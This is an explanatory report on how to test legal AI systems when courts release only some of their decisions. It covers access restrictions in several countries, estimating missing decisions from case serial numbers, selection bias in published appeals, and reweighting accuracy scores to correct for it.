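# Evaluating legal AI systems when judicial decisions are unpublished or restricted

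## What counts as an unpublished decision, and what a test of legal AI needs

A legal AI system is software that uses machine learning for legal research, predicting court rulings, drafting, or handling court documents. Lawyers, judges and members of the public use such systems. Developers train many of them on past court decisions, and testers also need decisions as a record of what the courts held. In many countries, courts release only some of their decisions. Some courts remove names and other details first, charge for each document, or forbid bulk copying. Coverage is the share of all decided cases whose decisions outsiders can obtain. Where coverage is low, testers have to rely on whichever decisions happen to be available.

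### Ways of restricting access

In ordinary language, an unpublished decision is one that the court has not released to the public. In a study of US immigration appeals, *Invisible Adjudication in the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, Kagan, Gill and Marouf (2018) drew a random sample of 1,646 cases from PACER, the federal courts' electronic system for dockets (running lists of everything filed and decided in a case). For the cases that judges had decided, they looked for the decisions in Westlaw and Lexis, the databases American lawyers normally search. Many were missing, especially from Westlaw. PACER showed that each case existed and that a court had ruled, but often only the parties could open the ruling. Elsewhere, courts withhold whole classes of decision by rule. China's Supreme People's Court (2016), for instance, keeps judgments about state secrets and juvenile crime off the internet, along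 with most cases that end in mediation.

US federal courts also use "unpublished" in a technical sense, for a ruling that the judges do not designate as precedent, meaning binding on later cases. Most such rulings are readable. Unpublished rulings made up 85.9% of the appeals courts' opinions and orders in the year to 30 September 2025, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-12*. A nationwide federal rule, reproduced in the Fourth Circuit's *Rule 32.1. Citing Judicial Dispositions* (2026), bars courts from prohibiting lawyers from citing those issued since the start of 2007, but leaves open how much weight a judge should give them. Kagan and colleagues therefore treat precedent and visibility as separate properties. A tester has to track both, because visibility determines whether the tester can get the text and precedent status affects what counts as a correct answer. A research tool that presents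 a non-binding ruling as binding has made a mistake, even if the ruling is real and the summary accurate.

South Korea charges for access to court decisions. Anyone can search recent final judgments online, according to the Supreme Court of Korea's *Public Services*, but Asia Business Daily's *Towards Full Disclosure of Judgments* puts the price at 1,000 won each. A research group would pay 10 million won for 10,000 judgments, before any annotation. Visitors who do not pay see a preview of about 1,000 characters. Chief judge Lee Jeonghyun complained in May 2026 that this is too little to tell whether a judgment is useful, according to Asia Business Daily's *Judicial Policy Institute Proposes Abolishing Judgment Viewing Fees and Disclosing Corporate Names*. Free sites can also limit access. *Online publication of court records* (Allard, Béziaud and Gambs, 2020) mentions quotas on CanLII, the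 main free site for Canadian case law, and CAPTCHAs, puzzles that block automated programs, on SOQUIJ, a Quebec legal publisher.

Korean courts also remove the names of individuals and, since 2019, of companies from decisions before release. A name is a direct identifier, a detail that identifies a person by itself, as an address or identity number does. A quasi-identifier, such as age, postcode or gender, identifies a person only in combination with others. In a judgment, the combination might be a job, an illness and a town. Pseudonymisation means replacing names and other identifying details with letters or invented substitutes, so that nobody can identify the person without further information. Anonymisation is a much stronger claim, that nobody in the text can reasonably be identified by any means, though courts often use the word for pseudonymisation. If a judgment about "A." still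 describes the one dentist in a village, a neighbour may work out who A. is, which is called re-identification.

The UK's National Archives publishes judgments on Find Case Law, which is free to read. Its *Open Justice Licence v2.0* lets people download judgments, quote them and build them into commercial products, but computational analysis needs a separate licence, which is free to apply for. The National Archives' *When you need permission* gives text mining, statistics across the full collection and AI training as examples, so the requirement covers most of what a tester of legal AI would want to do. The stated reasons for it are personal data and the proper administration of justice.

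China has a national database of judgments for court staff only. In November 2022 the authorities ordered all courts to upload their judgments to it, according to a leaked document described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s Steady Retreat From Transparency*. China Justice Observer, a website on Chinese law, says the database covers final decisions since 1 January 2021 and can be reached only through the courts' own network, so judges can search it but defence lawyers cannot. The top court launched a separate database for the public, which held about 3,700 rulings when the South China Morning Post published *China’s top court launches new database of verdicts*.

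One country can combine several of these restrictions. In Korea, readers pay for judgments with the names removed, and a court may decide not to release a judgment at all.

### Four kinds of system and how to test them

Testing any legal AI system requires questions like those real users ask, correct answers to score against, and cases that resemble those the system will handle in use. It also requires some information on the people affected, or errors that fall mostly on one group will go unnoticed. How hard these are to get depends on the task. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, sort legal tasks by whether a clear correct answer exists and whether the facts that determine it are available to the system. They note that the tasks that would change the profession most tend to be the hardest to evaluate.

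An AI research assistant takes a legal question, retrieves decisions and writes an answer that cites them. Small changes in wording can greatly alter a language model's output, so the test questions should come from practice, but developers share little about what users type. An exam question is a poor substitute for a tenant's message about a broken boiler. To mark the answers, a lawyer has to know which decisions bear on the question and check that each cited decision exists and supports the point. But if the tool cites a ruling that no public database contains, the lawyer cannot easily tell whether it is unpublished or invented. The tester would also want to know whether people without legal training, or people writing in a second language, get worse answers than lawyers do.

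Published decisions also raise the problem of benchmark contamination, which occurs when test material is in a model's training data and inflates its score because the model can reproduce the answers. Kapoor and colleagues give an example from programming. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved most of the puzzles on a competition site that were published before its training data ended, but failed on newer ones. Judgments copied across many websites carry the same risk. A decision that never left the courthouse is far less likely to be in anyone's training data, so it would make excellent test material if a tester could get it.

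An outcome predictor takes a description of a case and forecasts the result. The correct answer is usually clear, since the court either allowed the appeal or dismissed it, but choosing the input is harder. A lawyer wants the forecast before judgment, when only the claim, the evidence and the written arguments exist, so a fair test has to supply that material and nothing later. Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions. According to Kapoor and colleagues' summary of the review, only 12 did so, and many of the others gave the software text from the judgment, including the verdict. The choice of cases also matters. Many US immigration appeals end because the applicant withdraws, the two sides agree to send the case back, or someone fails to pay a fee. A test built from judgments leaves out these appeals, although a client who asks about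 her chances may well have a case that ends this way.

Checking a predictor for unfairness takes still more information. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that it wrongly predicted reoffending twice as often for Black defendants as for white ones. Counting these errors by race requires knowing each defendant's race and whether they reoffended, and few published judgments contain either.

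Drafting aids propose text to a judge or check what the judge has written. Reasonable lawyers disagree about how to write a legal document, so there is no single correct version of a whole judgment to test against. A tester would have to ask experienced judges to compare drafts without telling them which came from software. Narrow checks are easier to test. The US Social Security Administration uses a simple model that flags likely errors in benefit decisions, such as a refusal that ignores a medical claim the applicant had made. A tester can see whether the flag is right from the benefits claim and the text of the decision. Testing broader tools requires the whole case file. The Shanghai High People's Court's *上海“数字法院”（二期）-数助办案子系统建设项目采购需求*, a tender for the second phase of its "digital court", covers AI that prompts and assists judges as they handle cases, at every level of court in the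 city. An outsider without the files could not repeat a test of such a tool, or check whether its suggestions change with a party's sex or nationality.

Name-removal software finds identifying details in a judgment and replaces them, usually so that the court can publish it. Testers score it against a gold standard, a set of texts in which people have marked every detail that should be removed. Under the rules that Allard and colleagues describe, names, birth dates and account numbers must always be removed, but a small town, an unusually high income or a rare occupation is removed only if it could identify someone, and two careful annotators may differ on that. The test texts should include the kinds of case the court actually handles, because divorce judgments mention many relatives and tax judgments mention many companies. They must also be the original, unredacted judgments, which normally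 only the court has. Testers should also check whose names the software misses, since software trained on common local surnames may do worse on foreign ones.

### Recall, precision and F1

Suppose a judgment contains 10 names. The software blacks out 12 items, of which 9 are names and 3 are harmless words.

- Recall is the share of true items found: 9 of 10, or 90%.
- Precision is the share of found items that are true: 9 of 12, or 75%.
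- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.90 × 0.75 ÷ (0.90 + 0.75), or about 0.82.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so a crude method can't score well. If the judgment has 1,000 words and the software blacks out all of them, recall is 100%, precision is 1% and F1 is about 0.02. F1 treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, but missing a name is worse for privacy than blacking out a word unnecessarily. An unnecessary redaction makes a sentence harder to read, while the one name missed in the example might be the claimant's.

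Researchers score search tools in the same way, and low coverage distorts the recall they measure. Suppose 20 decisions bear on a question and 10 of them are public. A tool that finds 8 of the public ones has a recall of 40% across all 20, but a tester who can see only the public decisions will report 80%.

### Selection bias

Gaps in the record do less damage when they are random. Selection bias is error that arises because the available cases differ systematically from the unavailable ones. Suppose a court decides 1,000 asylum appeals and allows 100, then publishes 80 of the successful appeals and 120 of the failures. The success rate is 40% among the 200 published decisions but 10% among all 1,000. A predictor trained on the published decisions would expect applicants to win far too often, and testing it on the same decisions would not reveal the error. If the court had chosen the 200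 at random, about 20 would have been successes and the problem would have been small. The political scientist Stephen Wasby, whom Kagan and colleagues cite, compared research on published opinions alone to a drunk who looks for lost money under the street light because that is where he can see.

### Public justice and privacy

Courts work in public so that citizens can check them, and in common-law countries earlier decisions are part of the law. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a public hearing, and Allard and colleagues quote the maxim that "publicity is the very soul of justice". But judgments also describe illnesses, debts, crimes and broken marriages, and name witnesses as well as parties. When records were on paper, the effort of going to the courthouse gave these people a protection that lawyers call practical obscurity. A searchable database removes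 it, since anyone can pull out every divorce that involves children. Allard and colleagues argue that the two usual remedies are inadequate, because removing names leaves the quasi-identifiers in place and limiting access hinders both public scrutiny and software that needs large numbers of decisions. Korean judges are also divided between openness and privacy. Judge Lee wants the fee dropped or reformed and company names restored, partly so that developers can use the data for AI. Judge Kim Jaenam answers that a company's name can immediately reveal who runs it, and that free access would leave large volumes of data open to misuse.

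Anyone who has to rely on a legal AI system or regulate one faces three questions. How far can they trust a measured accuracy when the tester has only the decisions that a court chose to release? Can an outsider do a bias audit, a check for unjustified differences in how a system treats groups of people, when the published text does not show who belongs to which group? And do closed records favour whoever already holds a proprietary dataset, a collection that its holder controls and outsiders cannot freely inspect or copy?

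## Counting the decisions that are missing

Coverage is the number of decisions a court has released divided by the number of cases it decided, and outsiders often know only the first number. China publishes national caseload totals, but an individual court's total appears, if at all, in its annual work report, and a researcher would have to collect those reports from thousands of courts. In *Addressing Missingness in Serialized Bureaucratic Data* (2025), the political scientist Xiaohan Wu and five colleagues instead estimate how many cases a court handled from the case numbers on the judgments it released.

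Those judgments come from China Judgments Online, the public website where the Supreme People's Court has required courts to upload their decisions since 2014. The site held more than 166 million decisions in July 2026, according to *Missing Cases in China's Courts* (Wu and Yang, 2026).

### From case numbers to a caseload

Each division of a Chinese court numbers its cases every year in the order it receives them. If a division has published 60 judgments from one year and the highest case number among them is 240, it must have handled at least 240 cases that year. It probably handled a few more, because the last case of the year is unlikely to be among those published.

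The gaps between the published numbers give an idea of how many more. Up to 240 there are 180 numbers that nobody outside the court has seen. They fall into 60 gaps, one before each published number, so the average gap is 3. The stretch above 240 is probably about as long as the others, which puts the total at 243. With k published cases and a highest number m, the estimate N is:

N = m + (m − k)/k = m(1 + 1/k) − 1

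Coverage is k divided by N. Here that is 60 out of 243, or about 25%.

Probability theory leads to the same formula. If someone draws k numbers at random from 1 to N, the highest is on average k(N + 1)/(k + 1). Replacing that average with the observed m and solving for N gives the formula above. This is the minimum variance unbiased estimator, which means that it is right on average and that no other unbiased estimator has a smaller variance. With 60 judgments, the standard deviation is about 3.5 cases. With only 5 judgments and a highest number of 200, the estimate is 239 and the standard deviation is about 40, so the method is imprecise for courts that publish little.

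Statisticians know this as the German tank problem. From 1943 the Economic Warfare Division of the US Embassy in London used serial numbers on captured equipment to estimate German production. For June 1940 the formula gives 169 tanks a month, while conventional intelligence had estimated 1,000, according to *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (2026). German records later showed 122, so the statistical estimate was 39% too high and the intelligence estimate was about eight times the actual number. Clark, Gonye and Miller derive the formula in full in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem* (2021) and extend it to sequences that do not begin at 1. The Chinese calculation doesn't need that extension if each division restarts its numbering at 1 every year.

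### When the estimate goes wrong

The formula works if the published numbers are a random draw from all the numbers the division issued. The published decisions don't have to be representative in subject matter. If a court withholds every divorce, and divorces arrive evenly through the year, the remaining numbers are still spread evenly from 1 to N and the estimated total is about right.

The estimate becomes unreliable when publication depends on the date. Suppose the division in the example handled 300 cases but uploaded nothing numbered above 240, perhaps because the late cases were still open when staff did the uploading. The formula still gives 243 cases, so coverage appears to be 25% when it is 20%.

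A division that publishes nothing distorts the estimate more, because it leaves no numbers to work from and is missing from both the numerator and the denominator. If the court has a second division with 200 cases and no published judgments, the court's true coverage is 60 out of 443, or about 14%, but adding up the estimates would still give 25%. This is a real risk in China, where Wu and Yang report that some categories of case have disappeared from the website since 2021.

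Skipped case numbers make the estimate of missing decisions too high. German factories numbered gearboxes in an unbroken sequence but split chassis numbers into blocks for different models, according to *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* (2023). An analyst who overlooked the gaps between blocks would have overestimated the number of tanks. Similarly, if a court jumped from number 500 to number 1,001 in the middle of a year, 500 cases would seem to be missing when they never existed.

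The method also requires legible case numbers. Local courts had begun blacking them out, along with judges' names, and the Supreme People's Court told them to stop in January 2026, according to Caixin's *Beijing Orders Courts to Stop Redacting Judicial Identities in Online Rulings* (2026). A judgment without a visible number adds nothing to the estimate, and if the highest number is blacked out, the estimated total is too low. A machine-written timeline on Caixin's page dates the start of the practice to 2023. The estimates by Wu's team stop at 2022, so the problem would mainly affect their planned extension to 2023–2025.

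### How accurate the Chinese estimates are

To check the method, the researchers needed courts whose real totals they could find. They took the work reports of a random sample of 300 courts, added internal statistics from Henan province, and ended up with 110 data points. The median error was 4.1% for criminal cases and 9.5% for civil and administrative cases. (Administrative cases are mostly disputes between citizens and government agencies.)

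A median error of 9.5% is tolerable for most purposes. If a division decided 1,000 cases and published 400, estimating its total 9.5% too high or too low would put its coverage at 37% or 44% instead of 40%. But half of the data points had larger errors, and the median doesn't show whether the estimates tend to be too high or too low. At least 190 of the 300 sampled courts supplied none of the 110 data points. Courts that report their totals may upload decisions more regularly, so the method could do worse on the rest.

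The estimates by Wu's team have a little outside support. They rank Jilin province top in 2016, as did the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, which rates the transparency of fewer than 100 courts a year on a much wider set of criteria.

### What was public between 2013 and 2018

Wu and Yang estimate that Chinese courts published about 68% of their criminal cases, 57% of administrative cases and 40% of civil cases in those years. The civil figure is low partly because the rules keep divorces and most mediated settlements offline. Wu and Yang suspect that political sensitivity accounts for some of the missing administrative cases. Courts in many coastal provinces published a larger share of their cases than courts in the west, and courts in Xinjiang and Tibet often published much less. A test set sampled uniformly from the website would therefore have too many criminal cases and too many cases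 from coastal provinces.

These rates overstate how many cases have full text available, because Wu's team counts a case as available if its collection holds any record of it, and some records from mid-2018 onwards have only partial information. He Haibo, a law professor at Tsinghua University, gave figures for 2017 in a talk translated in Pekingnology's *Tsinghua law professors call for renewing open access to China's court judgments* (2023). He said that the documents published that year came to about 63% of the cases concluded, but close to 50% after excluding those with only basic details such as the case number and date.

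The 63% that He calculated looks high next to the 40% for civil cases, which make up most of the caseload. Two differences in method probably explain the gap. He looked at one good year, while Wu's team covered a period that includes the website's first years, when uploads were still climbing. He also divided documents by cases, and one case can produce several documents.

Some published decisions later disappeared. Liebman, Stern and colleagues (2023), in *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts*, used their own copy of all 42 million cases made public between January 2014 and September 2018 to study which criminal cases the website had since dropped. According to Wu and Yang's summary of that work, more than 600,000 criminal judgments went missing between 2020 and 2021. Two teams that download "all" the judgments for 2016 in different years will therefore get different datasets, and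 anyone trying to repeat a published accuracy test may find some of the test cases gone. Wu and Yang's own coverage rates still count deleted cases that they had already collected, so the rates describe what was once public, not what is public today.

### The fall after 2020 and the partial recovery

Uploads collapsed after 2020 and, according to Wu and Yang, have partly recovered since 2024. The sources disagree on the yearly totals.

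| Year | Pekingnology | Caixin | Supreme People's Court, as reported by Zhu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 19 to 23 million a year, 2018–2020 | 19.2 million | |
| 2021 | 16.68 million | | |
| 2022 | 8.93 million | 10.4 million | |
| 2023 | | about 5.1 million | |
| 2024 | | | about 9.7 million (worked back from 2025) |
| 2025 | | | almost 11 million |

The last column comes from *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II* (Zhu, 2026), which reports that almost 11 million judgments were put online in 2025, up 13.3%. Caixin's totals deserve less trust than the others because they appear in a summary that the site labels as AI-generated.

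The two figures for 2022 differ by about 1.5 million. Late uploads may explain part of the gap, because he found that some judgments from 2017 went online a year or two after they were issued, and Caixin's figures date from 2026, three years after his. The totals would also differ if one counted by date of judgment and the other by date of upload, and neither he nor Caixin says which date they used.

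The website's running total is another check. It was 143 million on 13 December 2023, according to Pekingnology, and 160 million on 7 January 2026, according to Caixin, a rise of about 17 million. But the court's own figures imply that about 20 million judgments went online in 2024 and 2025. Deletions could account for the difference, since Wu and Yang say the site continually adds and removes cases, but so could a difference in how the court and the website count. The number added on a single day is a poor guide to the annual total. The website added 1,781 judgments on 13 December 2023, a rate of about 650,000 a year, while the total for 2023 was about 5.1 million.

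Even 11 million is little more than half of what courts uploaded in 2020. Caseloads were rising as uploads fell, so coverage dropped faster than uploads did. The drop was steepest in administrative law. Courts concluded more than 670,000 administrative cases in 2022, and He could find 854 online, or about 0.13%. Serial numbers are nearly useless at that level, because most of the 3,638 courts in the data collected by Wu's team could not have had a single administrative judgment online that year. He could calculate the rate only because China publishes the national total.

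Wu and Yang do not yet know whether the recovery since 2024 is even across regions and case types. A developer who trains a predictor on recent administrative judgments needs to know that, because the overall rise could consist largely of ordinary civil cases.

### Why South Korea has several rates

Quoted disclosure rates for South Korean court decisions differ by a factor of about 75. *How lack of transparency in South Korea's courts* (Lee, 2025), an article for the news service MLex, reports a legal AI start-up's claim that courts publicly disclose only 0.08% of their decisions. *K-LegalDeID* (Choi, Kim and Chung, 2026), a paper on software that removes names from judgments, gives 5.97%, and both figures can be right because they count different things.

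The 5.97% is the share of judgments from which the courts had removed names, as they must before release. Choi and colleagues put the number of these judgments at about 1.6 million, citing National Assembly material from 2019. That implies a total of about 27 million judgments, which must have accumulated over many years. Asia Business Daily's *Personal Information in Court Rulings Now Removed by AI Instead of Humans* (2026) gives the figure a different meaning, describing 5.97% of all rulings as "being eligible for public disclosure". Eligibility depends on the law, and an eligible judgment may still be waiting to have its names removed.

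Lee does not explain the 0.08%. According to the article, the remaining decisions are either sealed or heavily redacted, so the start-up may not count heavily redacted judgments as disclosed. The figure may instead cover only the free site, one of two official channels that Park, Lee and colleagues (2021) describe in *사법분야 인공지능 발전을 위한 판결문 데이터 개선방안*, a Korean article on judgments as data for AI. Citing a bill introduced in parliament in 2020, they report that the site carries 3.2% of Supreme Court decisions and 0.003% of lower-court decisions. The two would average out at 0.08% if Supreme Court decisions made up about 2.4% of the total, which is plausible, though this is only a guess about where the start-up got its number.

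| Figure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | Decisions "publicly disclosed", according to a start-up | Not explained |
| 5.97% | Judgments with the names removed | All judgments, about 27 million by implication |
| 3.2% | Supreme Court decisions on the free site | All Supreme Court decisions |
| 0.003% | Lower-court decisions on the free site | All lower-court decisions |

The 0.08% cannot include judgments released through the other channel, the courts' paid service. That service released between 209,142 and 263,648 criminal judgments a year from 2013 to 2019. If 209,142 were 0.08% of a year's decisions, Korean courts would decide more than 260 million cases a year in a country of about 50 million people.

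The number of decisions a search finds depends heavily on the channel. In September 2021, Park and colleagues searched for lower-court criminal decisions under article 250 of the Criminal Act, which covers homicide. The free site returned 123 and the paid service 6,054. Most documents on the paid service were scanned images at that time, because searchable files became the rule only in July 2021 and the change did not apply to older judgments. A research group in 2021 could have used 123 free, machine-readable decisions, or paid for about 50 times as many and converted the scanned ones into text. Evaluators of a Korean research tool should state which of these collections they used.

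### Germany, Japan and the more open systems

German courts decide for themselves what to publish, and Park and colleagues observe that civil-law countries tend to release only the decisions they consider important. The Federal Court of Justice has put its rulings online since 2000, but practice in the states varies. Darji, Heckelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Segmentation and Processing of German Court Decisions from Open Legal Data*, built a public corpus of 251,038 German decisions from a 2022 copy of Open Legal Data, a free collection. They do not report how many decisions German courts issued over the same period, so the share included in the corpus cannot be calculated from their figures. Only 65.4% of the decisions in the corpus have a separate section on the facts, partly because judges who decide without a hearing often merge the facts into the reasons. Someone testing an outcome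 predictor would have to separate the facts from the reasoning by hand in many of the others, or leave those decisions out.

Japan's position is similar. According to the Ministry of Justice (2023), officials told a study group in April 2023 that the courts' website carries judgments chosen for their value as references. The ministry had convened the group to plan a database of civil judgments. A publication rate would be the number of judgments selected divided by the number Japanese courts deliver, but the number selected would still reflect an editor's choice and not the courts' ordinary work.

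Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, which runs the courts, puts judgments online, where anyone can search them by court, type of case, number, date or any word in the text and read them in full. An article from the Taiwan Bar Association (2023) raises the concern that the system is too open, because judgments may include people's illnesses, finances and criminal records. This suggests high coverage but doesn't measure it. US federal courts also publish by default, within 24 hours of a ruling according to Park and colleagues, but Kagan and colleagues found that many immigration rulings were missing from the databases that lawyers use. Among the countries compared here, China has the highest publication rate based on an estimate of all cases decided, at 68% for criminal cases between 2013 and 2018.

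### How far coverage limits the error

Even an exact rate doesn't show whether the missing cases differ from the published ones. If the division with 60 published judgments had withheld most of the cases the government lost, and those cases were spread evenly over the year, the formula would still give 243.

Coverage limits how wrong a tester can be. Suppose claimants won 15 of the 60 published cases, a success rate of 25%. If they lost all 183 unpublished cases, the true rate is 15 out of 243, or 6%. If they won all of them, the true rate is 198 out of 243, or 81%. With the same published success rate, the true rate would be between 17% and 49% at 68% coverage, and almost anywhere between 0% and 100% at the 0.13% coverage that He found for administrative cases in 2022.

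Those limits are worst cases, and the evidence is mixed on how far China's selection of published decisions departs from chance. *China's missing verdicts*, by the campaign group Safeguard Defenders, describes courts removing sensitive cases, sometimes in bulk and sometimes gradually. Wu and Yang agree that some politically sensitive categories became harder to obtain, but say the deletions of 2020 and 2021 looked somewhat ad hoc. To narrow the range between the limits, a researcher has to look at cases that the courts did not publish.

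## How published decisions differ from the rest

US federal courts keep a docket for nearly every case, even when the ruling is hard to find. A researcher can start from the docket, as Kagan and colleagues did for immigration appeals, and check whether the usual databases contain the decision. This is slow, and PACER charges 10 cents a page, but a few teams have done it. Others have compared published opinions with the courts' own statistics.

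### Trial courts

Boyd, Kim and Schlanger (2020), in *Mapping the Iceberg*, compared how employment discrimination suits, and the motions in them, appear in three sources: opinions published in the law reports, all opinions on Westlaw or Lexis, and the fuller records on PACER. A motion asks the judge for a ruling, for example to dismiss a claim before trial.

Broader sources contain a larger share of routine rulings. A long opinion on a new question of law may well appear in the printed reports, while an order that applies settled law might appear only on Westlaw. When a judge denies a motion in one line, the docket entry may be the only record.

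Boyd and colleagues found that the visibility of cases and motions varied enormously between sources. The choice of source also affected their findings on litigants' success rates and on whether judges appointed by presidents of different parties rule differently. They concluded that accurate research on trial courts will often require the dockets.

The suits come from a dataset on litigation by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination. The agency always has lawyers, so the gaps may be different for people who sue without a lawyer. Dockets also leave out disputes that settle before anyone files a case and criminal cases that never reach court.

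*Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip* (Siegelman and Donohue, 1990) compared published employment discrimination cases with the federal courts' administrative data. Cheng (2018), in *Selected Legal Applications for Bayesian Methods*, reports that the chance of publication in that study depended on who won. A 2007 study by Lizotte, which Cheng also reviews, found that summary judgments (rulings without a trial) were more likely to appear online when the plaintiff won.

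In 2015 Wininger and Cecil collected orders on motions to dismiss from Westlaw and PACER. According to Cheng, they found no significant difference in outcomes between the two databases, in contrast to the other comparisons. The size of the distortion seems to vary with the kind of ruling and the database, so a tester can't apply a correction from one study to another set of cases.

### Appeals

In the federal appeals courts, "unpublished" is a technical term for "not binding as precedent". In *Is Unpublished Unequal?*, Brown, Ford and colleagues (2021) examined 419,784 appeals decided between 2008 and 2018. They used a database from the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency. The database records the type of case, the parties and the outcome, but not the text of the opinion.

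| Type of appeal | Share with a published opinion |
|---|---|
| All appeals | 16.2% |
| Both sides had a lawyer | 26.2% |
| Only the person appealing had no lawyer | 2.1% |
| Civil appeals by prisoners | 5.3% |
| Immigration appeals | 6.3% |
| Securities and commodities | 49.0% |
| Environmental law | 59.3% |
| Death penalty cases (habeas corpus) | 62.3% |

People who appealed without a lawyer were about twelve times less likely to get a published opinion than people who had one. Part of this gap comes from prisoners' requests for permission to appeal, which courts mostly refuse in short unpublished orders. Without those requests, the publication rate for people with no lawyer rises to 2.8% and the gap shrinks to about nine times. The rate for prisoners is less certain than the others because the database is missing publication status for 24% of their civil appeals, compared with 13% of all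 appeals.

Brown and colleagues don't claim to know why the rates differ. Appeals without lawyers may raise fewer new legal questions, or judges may give them less attention. Richard Posner, a former appeals judge, told the *New York Times* that most judges regard litigants without lawyers as "kind of trash not worth the time of a federal judge". Whatever the reason, people without lawyers brought 48.6% of the appeals that ended in unpublished opinions and only 5.5% of those that ended in published ones.

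Publication rates also vary by location. The Seventh Circuit, based in Chicago, published decisions in 45.7% of its immigration appeals, while the Second Circuit, based in New York, did so in 2.7%. An immigration appeal in the Seventh Circuit was therefore about 17 times as likely to enter a test set of published decisions as one in the Second Circuit.

The most important difference for an outcome predictor is that reversals are overrepresented among published decisions. The appeals courts published 46% of the decisions in which they reversed the lower court and 16% of those in which they affirmed it. Based on Brown and colleagues' counts, reversals (including partial ones) made up about 18% of all affirmances and reversals, but nearly 40% of the published ones.

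The difference in affirmance rates changes what counts as a good score. Software that always answered "affirmed" would be right in just over 60% of published appeals and about 82% of all appeals. A predictor that scored 75% on published appeals would seem to have learned a good deal about the law, but the same score on all appeals would be worse than always answering "affirmed".

Brown's team drew 2,000 case numbers at random from six circuits and found a digital copy of the opinion for just over 1,400. Obtaining the unpublished opinions solves only part of the problem, because they are on average about a fifth as long as published ones, and some are a single sentence. To give a predictor the facts of such a case, a tester would have to find them in the lower court's file.

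### Apparent differences between judges

Political scientists have long used published appeals to study whether judges' politics affect their rulings. They generally assume that courts assign appeals to three-judge panels at random. If so, panels with different politics get similar cases, and any difference in results must come from the judges. But the judges also decide which rulings to publish, so the published cases may differ between panels even if the assigned cases did not.

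In *The Problem of Data Bias*, Carlson, Livermore and Rockmore (2020) used computational text analysis on more than 150,000 published appellate opinions from 1970 to 2010. They found that the kinds of published cases varied with the party affiliations of the judges on the panel. They concluded that the standard method can produce false findings about how judges affect outcomes.

In a hypothetical example, two panels each decide 100 similar asylum appeals and allow 20. The first panel publishes 10 of its successful appeals and 10 of its refusals. The second publishes 4 successful appeals and 16 refusals. In the published record, applicants win 50% of the time before the first panel and 20% before the second, although both panels allowed 20% of appeals. A predictor trained on these published decisions and the judges' names would wrongly learn that the first panel is more likely to allow an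 appeal.

However, some differences between judges persist when unpublished decisions are included. *Judges Judging Judges* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2024) studied more than 400,000 appeals from 1985 to 2020, including unpublished ones, to see whether panels treat trial judges who share their political affiliation differently. The effect became significant only after 2000. It was strongest in published cases but also appeared in unpublished ones, so studying only published opinions would have exaggerated it.

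The judges' sex and race are also related to what appears in the published record. In *Judicial Dark Matter*, Varsava, Livermore and colleagues (2024) examined reported decisions of the twelve regional appeals courts from 2001 to 2017 and found fewer panels with two women than the number of women on the bench would predict. They think uneven reporting is the most likely cause, but they infer this from the reported decisions alone, and uneven assignment of judges to panels could produce a similar pattern.

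In a separate study, Varsava compared published and unpublished opinions, mainly in the six circuits where judges sign a substantial number of the unpublished ones. With other factors held constant, men's opinions were more likely to be published than women's, and white judges' opinions more likely than Black judges'. Varsava calls the study a first attempt and draws no firm conclusion about the cause.

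### What a skewed sample does to a test score

Suppose a legal AI system gives the right answer in 90% of cases where the person has a lawyer and 60% of cases where the person doesn't. This is plausible, because people without lawyers may leave out facts that matter. If 80% of the published cases involve lawyers, the system's score on them is:

0.80 × 90% + 0.20 × 60% = 84%

If the true share of cases with lawyers is 45%, its accuracy across all cases is:

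0.45 × 90% + 0.55 × 60% = 73.5%

Both calculations use the same system. Its score on the published cases is 10.5 points too high because they contain too many of the cases it handles well.

The error can also reverse a comparison between products. A rival that is right in 80% of both published and unpublished cases would score lower than this system on published cases, 80% to 84%, but higher on all cases, 80% to 73.5%. A court or law firm choosing by the published test would buy the less accurate product for its caseload.

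The real gap in US federal appeals could be about as large. The person appealing had a lawyer in 94.5% of published opinions and, by Brown and colleagues' counts, in about 58% of all appeals. With those shares, the invented system would score about 88% on published opinions and 77.5% overall.

### Reweighting

A tester can correct for this by measuring accuracy in each group separately and combining the results in the true proportions. In a test on 100 published cases, 80 have lawyers and 20 don't. The tester counts each case with a lawyer as 0.5625 of a case (45 ÷ 80) and each case without one as 2.75 cases (55 ÷ 20). The system got 72 of the cases with lawyers right and 12 of those without, so its reweighted score is 72 × 0.5625 + 12 × 2.75 = 73.5 out of 100.

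To do this, the tester needs to know the true proportions, which can't come from the published cases. For federal appeals, the Federal Judicial Center's database supplies them, though the Center warns that its data on people without lawyers is more likely to contain errors. In *The SCALES Project*, Schwartz, Albrecht and colleagues (2024) describe a free database they built of federal court records, covering every case begun in 2016 and 2017. They write that without a project like this, buying the records of all federal cases from a single year could cost millions of dollars. China has no public equivalent. Case numbers there help researchers estimate how many decisions are missing, but they don't show which parties had lawyers.

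The sample also needs enough cases from each group. A random sample of 200 published federal appeals would include only about 11 by people without lawyers. If the system got 60% of those right, the standard error would be about 15 percentage points, and those 11 cases would have to represent 42% of the caseload. A tester could fix this by deliberately including more of these cases, since the appeals courts published about 3,300 such opinions over the period.

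The hardest condition to meet is that, within each group, the published cases resemble the unpublished ones. Published appeals by people without lawyers are the roughly 2% that judges thought worth making into precedent, so they are probably unusual. Suppose the system is right in 60% of those but only 45% of the unpublished appeals by people without lawyers. Its true accuracy would be about 65%, but the reweighted score would still be 73.5%, and nothing in the published cases would reveal the mistake.

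Testing more characteristics makes the assumption safer but leaves fewer cases in each group. Sorting cases by the twelve regional circuits, two outcomes and whether the person had a lawyer produces 48 groups, so a sample of 200 would average about four cases per group.

Some researchers try to avoid the problem by changing which cases they use. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), a study of whether language models treat people fairly in Chinese cases, reran its analysis without cases filed before 2014, when the rule requiring courts to publish most judgments took effect. This excludes the years when publication was most erratic, but the bias remains, since Wu and Yang estimate that courts published only about 40% of civil cases between 2013 and 2018.

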